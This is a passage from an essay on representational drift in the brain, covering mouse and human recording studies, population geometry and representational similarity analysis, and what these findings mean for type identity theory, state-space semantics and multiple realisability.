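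These mice only smelled the odours, so it is hard to know what, if anything, they judged. Schoonover and colleagues therefore paired one of the odours with an electric shock in other mice. These mice retreated from that odour, and not from others, throughout the experiment. The firing pattern for that odour still drifted at about 1.2 degrees a day, roughly as fast as the patterns for neutral odours. The mice presumably kept treating the smell as a sign of danger although the pattern in their olfactory cortex kept changing.

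Drift is stronger in some brain areas than in others. In the olfactory bulb, which passes signals on to the olfactory cortex, *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over long periods. Face-responsive neurons in monkeys have kept the same responses for up to a year, according to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*. Drift also depends on what the animal sees. In mouse visual cortex, responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to films changed considerably, as *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes in reviewing earlier work. Moving dots are much more like moving stripes than like a film, so drift in the viewer's visual cortex might be slight, even if it is considerable in areas that connect what she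 sees with what she does.

### Six mice in a figure-eight maze

Peters and colleagues recorded far more neurons than the earlier experimenters. A robot carried a microscope above each mouse's head and moved as the mouse pushed against it, keeping the animal on a fixed path around a figure-eight track. Six mice each did 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days, on average 3.5 days apart. The researchers imaged over 110,000 different neurons in visual, somatosensory (touch), motor and retrosplenial cortex (important for navigation). They could find only about half of one session's neurons in any other session, so they compared sessions using only the neurons they recognised in both.

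They divided the track into 36 stretches and, for each stretch, correlated the population's pattern in one session with its pattern in another. The correlation averaged 0.47 for adjacent sessions and 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. An exponential curve described the decline better than a straight line did:

$$\rho(\Delta t)=0.505\,e^{-\Delta t/9.51},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the separation between two sessions, counted in sessions. For two sessions that are five apart, or about two and a half weeks,

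$$\rho(5)=0.505\,e^{-5/9.51}\approx 0.505\times 0.591\approx 0.30.$$

The correlation halves every $9.51\times\ln 2\approx 6.6$ sessions, which is about 23 days.

The curve starts at about 0.5 rather than 1, presumably because of measurement error and variation between laps. Peters and colleagues also tried a curve that levels off above zero, as expected if part of the pattern were permanent. It fitted no better, so they infer that the old and new patterns would eventually be no more alike than expected by chance. This is an extrapolation, because the fitted curve is still at about a quarter of its initial height at the longest separation they tested.

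The mice's circumstances and movements also changed somewhat. Their reward, chocolate milk, came on the left side of the maze for the first ten sessions and on the right for the last four. But when the researchers statistically removed the neural activity they could predict from the mouse's position, speed, acceleration and push against the robot, the drift slowed only a little, with its time constant rising from 9.51 sessions to 11.35. The neural patterns also did not change most where the mice's behaviour changed most.

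All four areas drifted at nearly the same rate, including motor cortex, where most earlier researchers had found little drift. When the patterns in one area differed more between two sessions than its curve predicted, the patterns in the other areas usually did too (the correlation averaged 0.66). Peters and colleagues conclude that something coordinates drift across the cortex. Changes in how alert the mice were might have the same effect, and the team's measurements of movement would capture those changes only partly. The drift was orderly enough that the similarities between the patterns for different places hardly changed.

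### People in scanners

The best long-term evidence from people comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, which the scanner measures together. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed functional MRI scans of eight people who looked at thousands of photographs over a year.

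Most of the photographs differed from session to session, so Roth and Merriam couldn't simply compare the responses to one picture at different times. Instead, they built a model of each voxel that predicted its response from the orientation and fineness of the detail in a picture. They fitted each model to one session and tested it on the others. In all eight people, the predictions got worse as the time between sessions increased.

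The drift came from changes in each voxel's average level of response, not in which details it responded to. When the researchers subtracted each session's average from the responses, the drift disappeared. In mice, by contrast, individual neurons gained and lost their preferences. Roth and Merriam suggest that such changes may cancel out within a voxel, because a neuron that loses a preference has many neighbours that might gain it. Functional MRI could therefore miss much of the drift seen in mice. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* reports a change in the information in a pattern, not only in its average level. In the human insula, a region that processes taste, a decoder trained on one day's scans was worse at identifying tastes from another day's. For odours, the difference was not significant.

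Paulsen, Masaracchia and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Variability in Visual Processing versus Perceptual Stability*, looked at whether drift affects the difference between broad categories. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the combined magnetic fields of many neurons millisecond by millisecond. On eight days over about five months, one woman viewed the same 118 pictures for half a second each, 27 of animals and 91 of inanimate things such as a table or a washing machine. She wore a custom-fitted headcast to keep her head in the same position every time. The researchers excluded one day because they had ended the recording early, leaving seven days of data spanning 161 days.

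A statistical model could partly predict the date of a scan from her response to a picture, most accurately about 240 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Even so, the difference between her responses to animals and to inanimate things seemed stable. A classifier trained and tested on the same day distinguished the two with up to 63.0% accuracy, and one trained on one day and tested on another reached 61.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not decline significantly as the time between the two days increased.

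Paulsen and colleagues then analysed existing recordings of four other people, who had each done twelve sessions over 29 to 72 days. They could predict the scanning day in three of the four. A longer gap between sessions did not make it significantly harder to distinguish animate from inanimate things in the recordings of any of the four.

The main result is less secure than "any gap up to five months" might suggest. The woman's first four sessions took place within eight days of one another and the other three usable sessions within a later 16-day period, so every gap was either at most 16 days or between 137 and 161 days. Anything about the scanner that changed between the two periods could also have helped the model predict the date. Paulsen and colleagues raise this problem, giving noise from a nearby building site as an example. They reply that outside noise should affect the whole recording,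 whereas most of the information about the date came between 200 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The classifier was also only modestly accurate, so it could have missed a small decline.

### Why might the patterns change?

When researchers first reported drift, some suspected that they had lost track of their neurons. An electrode can slip and start recording a different cell, and two cells in an image can be hard to tell apart. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey review this worry in *Representational drift* (2022), along with the possibility that implants gradually damage the brain. They reply that electrodes and imaging show similar rates of drift, although the two methods should harm tissue in different ways.

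Schoonover and colleagues tested more directly whether slipping electrodes could explain the drift. They presented some odours every day and others only every eight days, and recorded the same neurons' responses to both. The patterns for the familiar odours drifted by about 0.4 degrees a day and those for the unfamiliar ones by about 0.9. If the electrodes had slipped, both sets of patterns should have changed at the same rate. When daily exposure ended, the drift for the familiar odours rose to about 1.0 degree a day. This also suggests that drift is related to learning, perhaps because the brain gradually overwrites what isn't practised.

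More troublingly, the animals or people may have changed how they took in the world. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026), Yuan, Serences and Aoi tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. As a picture became familiar, people looked at fewer parts of it, and the parts they looked at changed gradually from session to session. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each picture that each person had looked at less, and fed the dimmed pictures into an artificial neural network designed to resemble the visual system. The network's activity patterns drifted even though its connections stayed fixed.

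This result fits the contrast between films and stripes, because a film offers many more things to look at. It might also explain some of what Roth and Merriam found. The people in the existing dataset they used were told to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, but the eye-tracking data are not good enough to show whether they did. However, the changes in gaze that Yuan and colleagues found were tiny compared with the ordinary variation between viewings. The time between sessions accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in how far apart two gaze patterns were. Yuan and colleagues also recorded no brain activity, so they showed that changes in gaze can produce drift, but not how much of the drift in real brains comes from such changes. Eye movements are unlikely to explain drift in responses to odours, although mice might sniff differently as a smell becomes familiar.

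Arousal is harder to rule out. Schoonover and colleagues argue that changes in an animal's internal state would make its responses fluctuate around a constant level, whereas the changes they saw accumulated. Roth and Merriam point out that arousal could also change steadily, for instance as people get used to lying in a scanner week after week. A slow decline in arousal would produce changes that accumulate too. But it would not easily explain why responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same session, so the objection is stronger against the human results than against those from the olfactory cortex.

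Most theorists have assumed that drift comes from changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that changes in excitability, meaning how easily a neuron fires, might be enough to cause it. Suppose several neurons each prefer a different direction of motion and inhibit those with similar preferences. If the neuron that prefers "right" becomes less excitable, it fires less and so inhibits the neurons with similar preferences less. Those neurons then fire more when the dots go right, so their preferred directions appear to shift towards "right" even though no connection has changed.

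Haimerl and Machens simulated a network of 2,592 neurons whose excitability varied randomly from day to day. Neurons dropped out of the code and came back about as often as in the mouse parietal cortex, and the match between patterns on different days declined much as it had in the olfactory cortex. A decoder fitted to one day's activity did badly on other days, but the network's own fixed output weights still recovered the stimulus. In this model, an experimenter could see a lot of drift even though the rest of the brain received nearly the same signal. The model also yields a testable prediction that changes in excitability can shift a neuron's preferred direction only by a limited amount, whereas random changes to the synapses could eventually move it anywhere.

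Researchers have not agreed on how to explain drift. According to The Transmitter, about 100 neuroscientists discussed it at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia in April 2023, and began by voting on a list of possible explanations. Their votes were widely spread. Some thought drift was an unavoidable side effect of continued learning, others thought it was a way of encoding information, and five attributed it mainly to measurement artefacts or weak analysis. By the end of the meeting, nobody definitely held that last view. David Leopold, who attended, objected that people were using one phrase for different processes. He also questioned whether anyone should have expected neurons to respond the same way under constant conditions, since the brain's function is to adapt.

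### Did the thought stay the same?

To show that one thought can come with different firing patterns, researchers have to hold the thought constant. The drift experiments hold constant a stimulus, a place, a category or a behaviour, none of which is a thought that could be true or false. Peters and colleagues' mice followed a fixed path with no choices to make. The woman in Paulsen and colleagues' scanner only looked at the pictures. She may have thought "that's a dog" the first time and "the dog again" months later, or been thinking about something else. The people in Roth and Merriam's data had to recognise pictures they had already seen, so a photograph called for a different judgement the second time it appeared.

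Driscoll and colleagues' maze comes closest, because the mice had to act on what they had seen. But on correct trials the mice always turned left when the walls were white, so the activity might have represented the colour of the walls, the coming turn or both. A mouse might also start by remembering the colour and later rely on habit, without any change in how often it turned correctly. In that case, some of the drift would reflect a change in the mouse's thoughts.

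But a defender of type identity can't use this reply every time. If the only evidence that the thought has changed is that the firing has changed, no recording could count against the theory. The reply is harder to defend in the case of the mice that kept retreating from one odour, since nothing in their behaviour suggests that they came to regard it differently. The defender could still answer that the olfactory cortex represents the smell but not the judgement that it means danger, which may depend on activity elsewhere.

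The dot task would be a better test. Researchers could follow the same neurons in MT and LIP for weeks while a monkey judged the direction of motion, and vary how it had to report its answer. They could then compare the patterns for "right" on different days without confusing them with the patterns for a particular eye movement. None of the drift experiments described here did this.

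## Can something more abstract than the firing pattern stay the same?

Individual neurons change their responses over weeks, but Peters and colleagues found that the similarities between the firing patterns for different places in a maze hardly changed. A thought might therefore correspond to a firing pattern's position relative to other patterns, rather than to any particular pattern. An imaginary brain with two neurons illustrates this. Each pair of numbers gives the spikes per second of neuron 1 and neuron 2 when the brain's owner looks at something and judges what it is.

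| Judgement | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's a dog" | (10, 2) | (2, 10) |
| "It's a cat" | (8, 5) | (5, 8) |
| "It's a table" | (2, 10) | (10, 2) |

Between the two days, the neurons have swapped roles. On day 1 the distance between the patterns for "dog" and "cat" is

$$\sqrt{(10-8)^2+(2-5)^2}=\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6,$$

and on day 2 it is the same. On both days the distance from "dog" to "table" is about 11.3 and from "cat" to "table" about 7.8.

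But the pattern (2, 10) goes with "table" on day 1 and with "dog" on day 2. This is a bigger problem for type identity than one content going with two patterns. If that were the only problem, a defender could say that judging "dog" is having either (10, 2) or (2, 10). Here, that would mean the owner judges "dog" every time she looks at a table, so the defender has to limit the identity to a single day.

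What stays the same in the example is the population geometry, which consists of the distances and angles between patterns. Swapping the neurons is an orthogonal transformation, one that only rotates or reflects the space of patterns. We can write it as a matrix:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q\begin{pmatrix}10\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\10\end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it is. It follows that $Q$ never changes the distance between two patterns $x$ and $y$:

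$$\|Qx-Qy\|^2=(x-y)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2.$$

Real neurons are unlikely to swap roles so neatly, but a rotation can also give each neuron a little of many others' roles. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, compare drift to turning a chess pawn with a circle drawn on it. Every point on the circle moves, but the circle keeps its shape. They illustrate this with recordings from the auditory cortex of 12 mice that heard 15 pure tones. Over several days, individual neurons' responses changed, while the correlations between the population's responses to different tones stayed largely the same.

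Drift does not necessarily preserve the geometry. If connections between neurons changed at random, the overlap between the patterns for two sounds would fluctuate. Eppler and colleagues propose that the brain keeps relearning the regularities in its surroundings, and that this restores the arrangement of the patterns. If they are right, the geometry is stable partly because those regularities are stable.

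### Comparing brains by their geometry

If only the geometry matters, researchers can compare two brains without knowing which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other. The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers record the pattern for each stimulus in each brain and measure the distance between every pair of patterns within that brain. They then correlate the two lists of distances.

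Suppose a second person has three relevant neurons, and her patterns are (6, 1, 1) for "dog", (5, 3, 2) for "cat" and (1, 6, 4) for "table". The distances between her patterns are about 2.4 for dog and cat, 7.7 for dog and table, and 5.4 for cat and table. The first person's were 3.6, 11.3 and 7.8. The correlation between the two sets of distances is over 0.99, although we can't compare the firing patterns directly, since each of hers has three numbers and each of the first person's has two. A high correlation is easy to get with only three distances, so real studies use many more stimuli. Brain scans show the same kind of ordering. According to *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, the pattern for a photograph of a cat is more like the pattern for a dog than like the pattern for a truck.

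Researchers can also look for the transformation that turns one person's patterns into another's. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two people's patterns for the same series of stimuli, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that makes

$$\|XQ-Y\|^2$$

as small as possible. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues did this with people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. They treated each voxel in a region of the visual system as one dimension, and rotated each person's patterns until those for the same moments of the film lined up as well as possible. A classifier trained on other people's aligned scans could then identify which part of the film a person was watching, much more accurately than when the researchers had matched the brains only by anatomy. Orthogonal transformations can't change distances, so the method could succeed only because the people's geometries were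 already alike.

How alike two patterns are depends on the measure. Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron brain start to fire 10 more spikes per second whatever the owner sees. "Dog" is now (20, 12) and "table" is (12, 20). The distance between them is still 11.3, but the angle between them, measured from the point where neither neuron fires, has shrunk from 67 degrees to 28. A researcher who compares only distances will find no change. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the field has many competing measures and has not settled what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, also study the topology of the patterns, which is roughly which patterns are neighbours, whatever the exact distances. A defender of structural identity therefore has to say which abstract structure she means.

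Two systems can also have the same geometry for different reasons. If every dog and cat in a set of photographs is on grass and every table is indoors, a system that responds only to backgrounds will put "dog" near "cat" and far from "table", as a system that recognises animals would. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers can be wrong to infer a shared mechanism from a shared geometry, and that such mistakes could explain contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble primate visual systems.

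### How can the rest of the brain keep up?

A stable geometry doesn't help an animal if the neurons that receive the signals can't adjust when the firing patterns change. Suppose another neuron subtracts the firing of neuron 2 from that of neuron 1, and a positive result makes the person say "animal" while a negative one makes them say "furniture". On day 1 the result is 8 for a dog, 3 for a cat and −8 for a table. On day 2 every distance is unchanged, but the results are −8, −3 and 8, so the person calls the table an animal and the dog and the cat furniture.

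This would not happen if the firing changed only in ways that the receiving neuron ignores. If both neurons fire three more spikes for a dog, giving (13, 5), the difference is still 8. The alternative is for the receiving neuron to change too. If $w$ stands for its weights, here 1 and −1, then turning the weights in the same way as the patterns leaves the result as it was:

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx)=w\cdot x.$$

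Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, looked for both of these in Driscoll and colleagues' recordings from mice in a virtual T-shaped maze. On any one day, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity gave the mouse's position in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of about 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. The same weights gave larger errors on other days, and the errors grew as more days separated the recordings.

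Rule and colleagues then looked for a single set of weights that would work on every day, using 101 to 146 neurons per mouse that they could follow through seven to ten sessions. The best fixed weights were slightly but significantly less accurate than weights fitted afresh each day, but much more accurate than they would have been if the drift were random. So some, but not all, of the drift was of a kind that doesn't affect a fixed readout.

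To deal with the rest, Rule and colleagues let a simple learning rule adjust the weights after each error. Changes of about 10% a day were enough to keep up, compared with 93% a day to get the same performance under simulated random drift. The rule requires the size of the error in each estimate, so in the simulation the researchers supplied the mouse's true position. They hypothesize that a brain might get error signals from mismatches between its areas, or between its representations and the world.

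The visual cortex may need less correction. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) found that classifiers trained to distinguish responses in mouse primary visual cortex lost little or no accuracy from day to day, even though the neurons that were most active early on tended to become less active. Choosing between a few options presumably tolerates more drift than estimating an exact position. If so, a readout that distinguishes right from left might still work after changes that would make a readout of the precise angle of motion inaccurate.

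A readout might even adjust to drift without feedback about the right answer. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026), each simulated neuron fires most for a particular direction, and neurons with similar preferred directions tend to fire together. If a neuron starts to fire with a new group, its preferred direction has probably changed, and the readout can adjust the weight it gives that neuron. Micou and O'Leary found that such changes are easier to distinguish from noise when a few neurons change a lot than when all of them change a little.

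They then estimated that sudden jumps account for about 74% of the drift in the parietal cortex of real mice and about 58% in the visual cortex, although this difference could be due to chance. They present their readout as the best any such mechanism could do and do not claim that brains use it.

An identity theorist might accept all this and identify "dog" with the firing of the receiving neuron instead. If that neuron gets 8 for a dog on both days, its firing can be the same on both days. Rule and colleagues note that some sensory and motor areas can be very stable, but Peters and colleagues found drift in all four of the areas they recorded, including motor cortex. To find out whether any stage of processing is stable, researchers would have to record a drifting population and the neurons that receive its signals at the same time, as Micou and O'Leary recommend. If every stage drifts,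 the fit between the firing patterns and the receiving neurons' weights stays constant, but that fit is not itself a firing pattern.

### Content as a position in a space

Philosophers were arguing about geometry before anyone had discovered drift. In the 1980s Paul Churchland proposed what became known as state-space semantics, the view that a representation has its content because of its position in a space of possible activity patterns. On this view, "dog" and "cat" are similar in meaning because their patterns are close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that this would explain several psychological findings, such as why people largely agree about which things are similar and why they recognise a word more quickly after a related one.

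Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had explained what makes two concepts close within one space, but not what makes two people's spaces the same. The spaces would need to have the same dimensions. If one dimension of my space is furriness, the corresponding dimension of yours has to be furriness too, and Churchland would need to explain what makes it so. Fodor and Lepore called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again". The difficulty seems even worse if each neuron is a dimension, since no two brains have the same number of neurons.

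They also objected to the theory's holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on the contents of all the person's other thoughts. If "dog" gets its content from its distances to everything else, someone who learns what a lemur is may slightly change what she means by "dog". Two people who know different things would never mean quite the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate.

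Laakso and Cottrell agreed that contents depend on their relations to other contents but thought that two people's contents could still be compared. They proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing the distances. They tested this on small artificial networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received the intensity of the reflected light at several wavelengths, in one of three numerical codes. Others received only each sample's number in a list sorted by colour. Laakso and Cottrell thought of these as different species with different sense organs. Each network had 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples.

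In their first experiment, all the networks had three hidden units, the units between input and output. The distances between hidden patterns correlated above 0.87 between networks that used the same code for the light, and above 0.8 between networks that used different codes. In the second experiment, the number of hidden units varied from three to ten, so the networks' spaces had different numbers of dimensions, but the average correlation between networks with the same kind of input was still 0.93. The distances between hidden patterns correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs (0.23 for light and 0.33 for list numbers), so the networks were not just copying their inputs.

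These results answer the claim that spaces with different numbers of dimensions can't be compared, but they don't show that having the same content consists in having the same geometry. Laakso and Cottrell had trained all the networks to give the same five answers, but in the second experiment the correlation between networks given light and networks given list numbers was only about 0.3. Either these networks did not represent the same colours, or networks can represent the same colours with rather different geometries. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low figure to insufficient training. In a longer paper in 2000, they compared how the distances ranked by size instead of comparing the distances themselves. Shea reports in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) that all networks with at least three hidden units then matched well, whatever their inputs.

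Churchland adopted this measure in 1998. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied to what they saw as an attempt to rescue theories of meaning by replacing sameness of meaning with similarity. According to Shea, they argued that an extra unit must add an extra dimension of meaning. For example, a space for things that are wet and drinkable can't have the same contents as a space for things that are wet, drinkable and H2O. Shea answers that this argument assumes each unit stands for a feature. If content depends instead on how the patterns are arranged, an extra unit may add nothing to what a network represents.

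Fodor and Lepore also argued that contents can't be similar unless they could be identical. Shea agrees but thinks the theory allows for identity, since two networks would have identical geometries if the correlation between their distances were exactly 1, even if that never happens in practice. Relying on similarity alone is still a problem because similar contents can differ in truth. "The dots are moving right" can be true while "The dots are moving right and very slightly up" is false. If two viewers' contents are only similar, one viewer being right doesn't guarantee that the other is wrong, and Frege's point was that people who disagree must be disagreeing about the same thing.

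### Which point is which?

If the patterns for different directions of motion lie on a ring, the distances between them can't show which direction the viewer is judging. With eight evenly spaced directions, 16 ways of matching directions to patterns preserve every distance. Eight are rotations, and the other eight also reverse the order. In 14 of the 16, the pattern for "right" is matched to a different direction.

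We need very little outside information to identify the correct assignment. If we know which pattern goes with "right", only two of the 16 assignments are left, the correct one and one that swaps up and down. If we also know which pattern goes with "up", only the correct one remains. But this information has to come from something other than the distances, such as what makes the neurons fire or what the viewer does as a result.

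Not all sets of patterns are so symmetrical. The distances between the patterns for "dog", "cat" and "table" are all different, so no reshuffling of the three preserves them. If a whole brain's geometry is irregular enough, the distances might determine which pattern in one person corresponds to which in another, but they still wouldn't determine what either pattern is about. Three towns along a nearly straight road might be separated by the same distances in kilometres (3.6, 7.8 and 11.3), and the three patterns would then serve equally well as a map of the towns.

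The experiments don't avoid this problem, because the researchers begin by labelling each pattern with the stimulus that produced it. Laakso and Cottrell state this assumption. Haxby and colleagues relied on knowing which patterns occurred at the same moment of the film. A match between two labelled geometries is an important discovery about brains, but it can't show that the geometry determines the labels.

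Micou and O'Leary ran into the same problem in their simulation. The correlations between neurons showed how far apart two neurons' preferred directions were, but not which way either pointed. The readout therefore had to start from the previous day's information about the neurons' preferences. So even inside a brain, the present geometry may not be enough without some history.

Churchland's 1998 theory allows for this. Shea quotes him as saying that the content of a point depends on its position among other contentful points and on its "causal relations to stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". With that addition, the theory can distinguish the content "right" from "left" and "dog" from "town". But then neither content nor judging that the dots are moving right is a matter of geometry alone.

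A single burst of firing also has no geometry of its own. In the half-second when the viewer judges "right", her neurons produce one pattern, and the patterns for the other seven directions occur at other times or not at all. Her pattern's place in the structure depends on how her neurons would have fired if the dots had moved differently. In the two-neuron brain, bursts of (2, 10) on day 1 and day 2 belong to judgements of different types, even though they may match spike for spike. So someone who accepts structural identity can't say that a judgement's type depends only on the firing at the time. They can still accept token identity, because a burst that is one judgement might have been another, just as the professor of anatomy might not have been dean.

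### What counts as the same vehicle?

Shea uses geometry for a more modest purpose. On his view, distances help to identify the vehicles in a network, the things that carry content, but they are not part of the content. He thinks that most writers on artificial networks chose the wrong vehicles. They took each hidden unit to stand for a feature and each pattern to stand for a combination of features, which produced strange contents that differed from one network to the next. He sets out four criteria for classifying vehicles, which he published again in a paper of 2007. A good classification should:

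1. capture a property of the mechanism by which the network does its task;
2. leave out the details of particular weights and particular activation patterns;
3. apply to other networks trained on the same task;
4. help to explain how the network deals correctly with cases it has never met.

A list of a network's connection weights meets the first criterion but fails the second and third. Shea's candidates are clusters, groups of patterns that lie close together. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Its makers trained it only to produce individual sounds, but the patterns in its hidden layer fell into one large group for vowels and another for consonants. A new word can produce a pattern that is new to the network, and the network will still process the word correctly if the pattern falls within the right cluster.

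Patterns that are close together send nearly the same signals to the next layer, so the clusters reflect how the network itself processes them and are more than a convenient summary for researchers. Shea bases a cluster's content on the features of the world that its members have in common and that matter for the network's task. Two networks can therefore have clusters with the same content even if they arrange them differently, which avoids the holism that Fodor and Lepore objected to.

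Drift is a problem for this account. Shea holds that if representations are real, those with the same content in one thinker must be physically similar. In the two-neuron brain, all the patterns for dogs might lie close to (10, 2) on day 1 and close to (2, 10) on day 2. These clusters are far apart, so patterns with the same content would not be physically similar. Shea could reply that the brain on day 2 is in effect a different network, and his third criterion allows different networks to share vehicles. But then the dog vehicles on the two days count as the same because they respond to the same things and do the same job, not because the firing is similar.

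### Are the researchers' patterns the brain's own?

Several philosophers now hold that vehicles are real even if the content we assign to them is partly a matter of convenience. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that this view has its own problem. The best evidence that something is real, and not produced by a faulty instrument, is that researchers can find it again on other days, in other animals and with other tools. But to find the same pattern again, they have to know what counts as the same.

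One common technique makes active neurons glow green under a special light. If a mouse does the same thing on two days and different cells glow, whether the pattern has recurred depends on what defines it. It might be defined by which cells are active, how they are connected, where they send their signals, or the timing, number or rate of their spikes. Requiring an exact match would be hopeless, because connections differ from brain to brain and change within a brain. Mace thinks neuroscientists manage in practice by coarse-graining, which means leaving out detail until the patterns match. They smooth the spike times, average over a group of animals, or accept any active group of cells in the right region.

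She adapts Shea's criteria to the brain and finds the weakness in the second one. Leaving out detail can make patterns easier to recognise but discard what the brain uses. In an extreme case, we could add up the spikes of both neurons in the two-neuron brain, which gives 12 for "dog", 13 for "cat" and 12 for "table" on both days. The total is stable but doesn't distinguish "dog" from "table".

Mace considers two other ways to show that a vehicle is real. Researchers might develop a tool that detects only real vehicles, but they could check the tool only if they already knew which vehicles were real. They might instead change the suspected vehicle and see what happens, but she argues that present methods change too much at once to show which property made the difference.

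In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace applies the argument to engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain. Some researchers look for engrams in molecules, some in synapses and some in groups of neurons. Even those who favour groups of neurons have no principled way to decide where a group ends, and adding a few cells might give a better description of the same vehicle or pick out a different one. Coarse-graining, such as defining a group by the percentage of cells active in a region, helps with that problem. But it doesn't rule out the synapses or the molecules as the vehicle, since they change at the same time. Mace describes these as limits on what we know, and suggests treating vehicles as useful posits.

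The realist's best answer is that the total of 12 leaves out a difference that matters to the brain. The brain's owner can tell dogs from tables, so something in the brain must be sensitive to that difference. The right amount of detail therefore depends on which differences in firing affect the neurons that receive the signals, rather than on the researcher's choice. Shea suggests something similar when he proposes measuring the distance between two patterns partly by how differently the next layer responds to them.

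This gives the realist a test. If researchers alter the firing in ways their description ignores, nothing downstream should change, but if they alter it in ways the description counts, the judgement should change. Mace accepts much of this. She thinks a neural representation has properties that some later area responds to and uses, and her ways of testing whether a pattern is a vehicle include blocking it and recreating it. So the realist can say what it would take to discover the brain's own units, although present methods are too coarse to complete the test for any one thought.

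Passing the test would still not be enough to establish type identity. If the receiving neurons adjust their weights as the patterns drift, the set of patterns they respond to in the same way also changes. In the two-neuron brain, they respond to (2, 10) as "table" on day 1 and as "dog" on day 2. The vehicle for "dog" is real on each day, but the firing for "dog" on the two days shares nothing that distinguishes it from the firing for "table".

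## Does variable realisation refute the identity theory?

Philosophers were using variation between brains as an argument against type identity long before anyone had recorded representational drift. Applied to the dots, the argument runs:

1. If judging "right" is the same property as having firing of kind N, then nobody judges "right" without having N, and nobody has N without judging "right".
2. People judge "right" sometimes with firing of kind N and sometimes with firing of another kind.
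3. So judging "right" is not the same property as having firing of kind N.

Premise 1 follows from Leibniz's law. With $J$ for judging "right", $x$ for a person and $t$ for a time,

$$J=N \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,\forall t\,\bigl(J(x,t)\leftrightarrow N(x,t)\bigr).$$

The argument is valid, so most of the debate is about premise 2, the claim that the firing differs in kind while the judgement stays the same. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) say that the identity theory had few supporters by the mid-1970s. They think philosophers accepted premise 2 much too easily.

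### From octopuses to a single brain

Hilary Putnam made the argument in 1967, in a paper he later republished as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He wrote that an identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs share when they feel pain, and that could not occur in the brain of any creature incapable of pain. Putnam admitted that evolution might have produced such a state more than once, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved very similar eyes. But the identity theory was meant to cover every kind of mental state, so one exception would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that hunger, for example, has different physical counterparts in octopuses and mammals.

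Putnam was predicting what physiologists would find, and his examples compared species. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, added variation within a species. They pointed out that one organism is often in the same type of psychological state at different times, and cited the psychologist Karl Lashley's view that many brain structures can serve the same function. In right-handed people, for instance, language usually develops in the left hemisphere, but after an early injury it can develop in the right. This example still compares one person with another, and Block and Fodor had no recordings of one brain making the same judgement in two ways.

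In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to every science except physics. Gresham's law, for example, describes what happens in monetary exchanges under certain conditions. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some signing a cheque. Fodor argued that although each exchange is a physical event, it would be a coincidence "on a cosmic scale" if they all belonged to one physical kind. He expected psychology to be similar, with quite different neural structures serving the same function "across times or across organisms".

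He also wrote that there were no firm data for anything beyond the roughest match between types of psychological state and types of neurological state. That is no longer true. Within one recording session, a weighted sum of the firing of a few hundred LIP neurons is closely related to which way a monkey will answer. The evidence for variation has also improved, because researchers can now follow the same neurons for weeks.

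### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

The clearest example of the same activity arising in different ways is a much simpler circuit, a small group of neurons that makes the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters contract in a regular sequence. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the electrical properties of the cells and the strengths of the seven connections between them. About a fifth produced roughly the right rhythm. About 450,000, or 2% of the total, also kept its timing within the range measured in real lobsters. Some of these had very different cells and connections but almost indistinguishable activity.

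In the simulations, the firing pattern stayed the same while the properties of the cells and connections that produced it varied. The result therefore directly supports premise 2 only if N is a kind of cell or wiring, which is close to what Putnam meant by a physical-chemical state. If N is a kind of firing pattern, an identity theorist can accept that all 450,000 circuits produce N.

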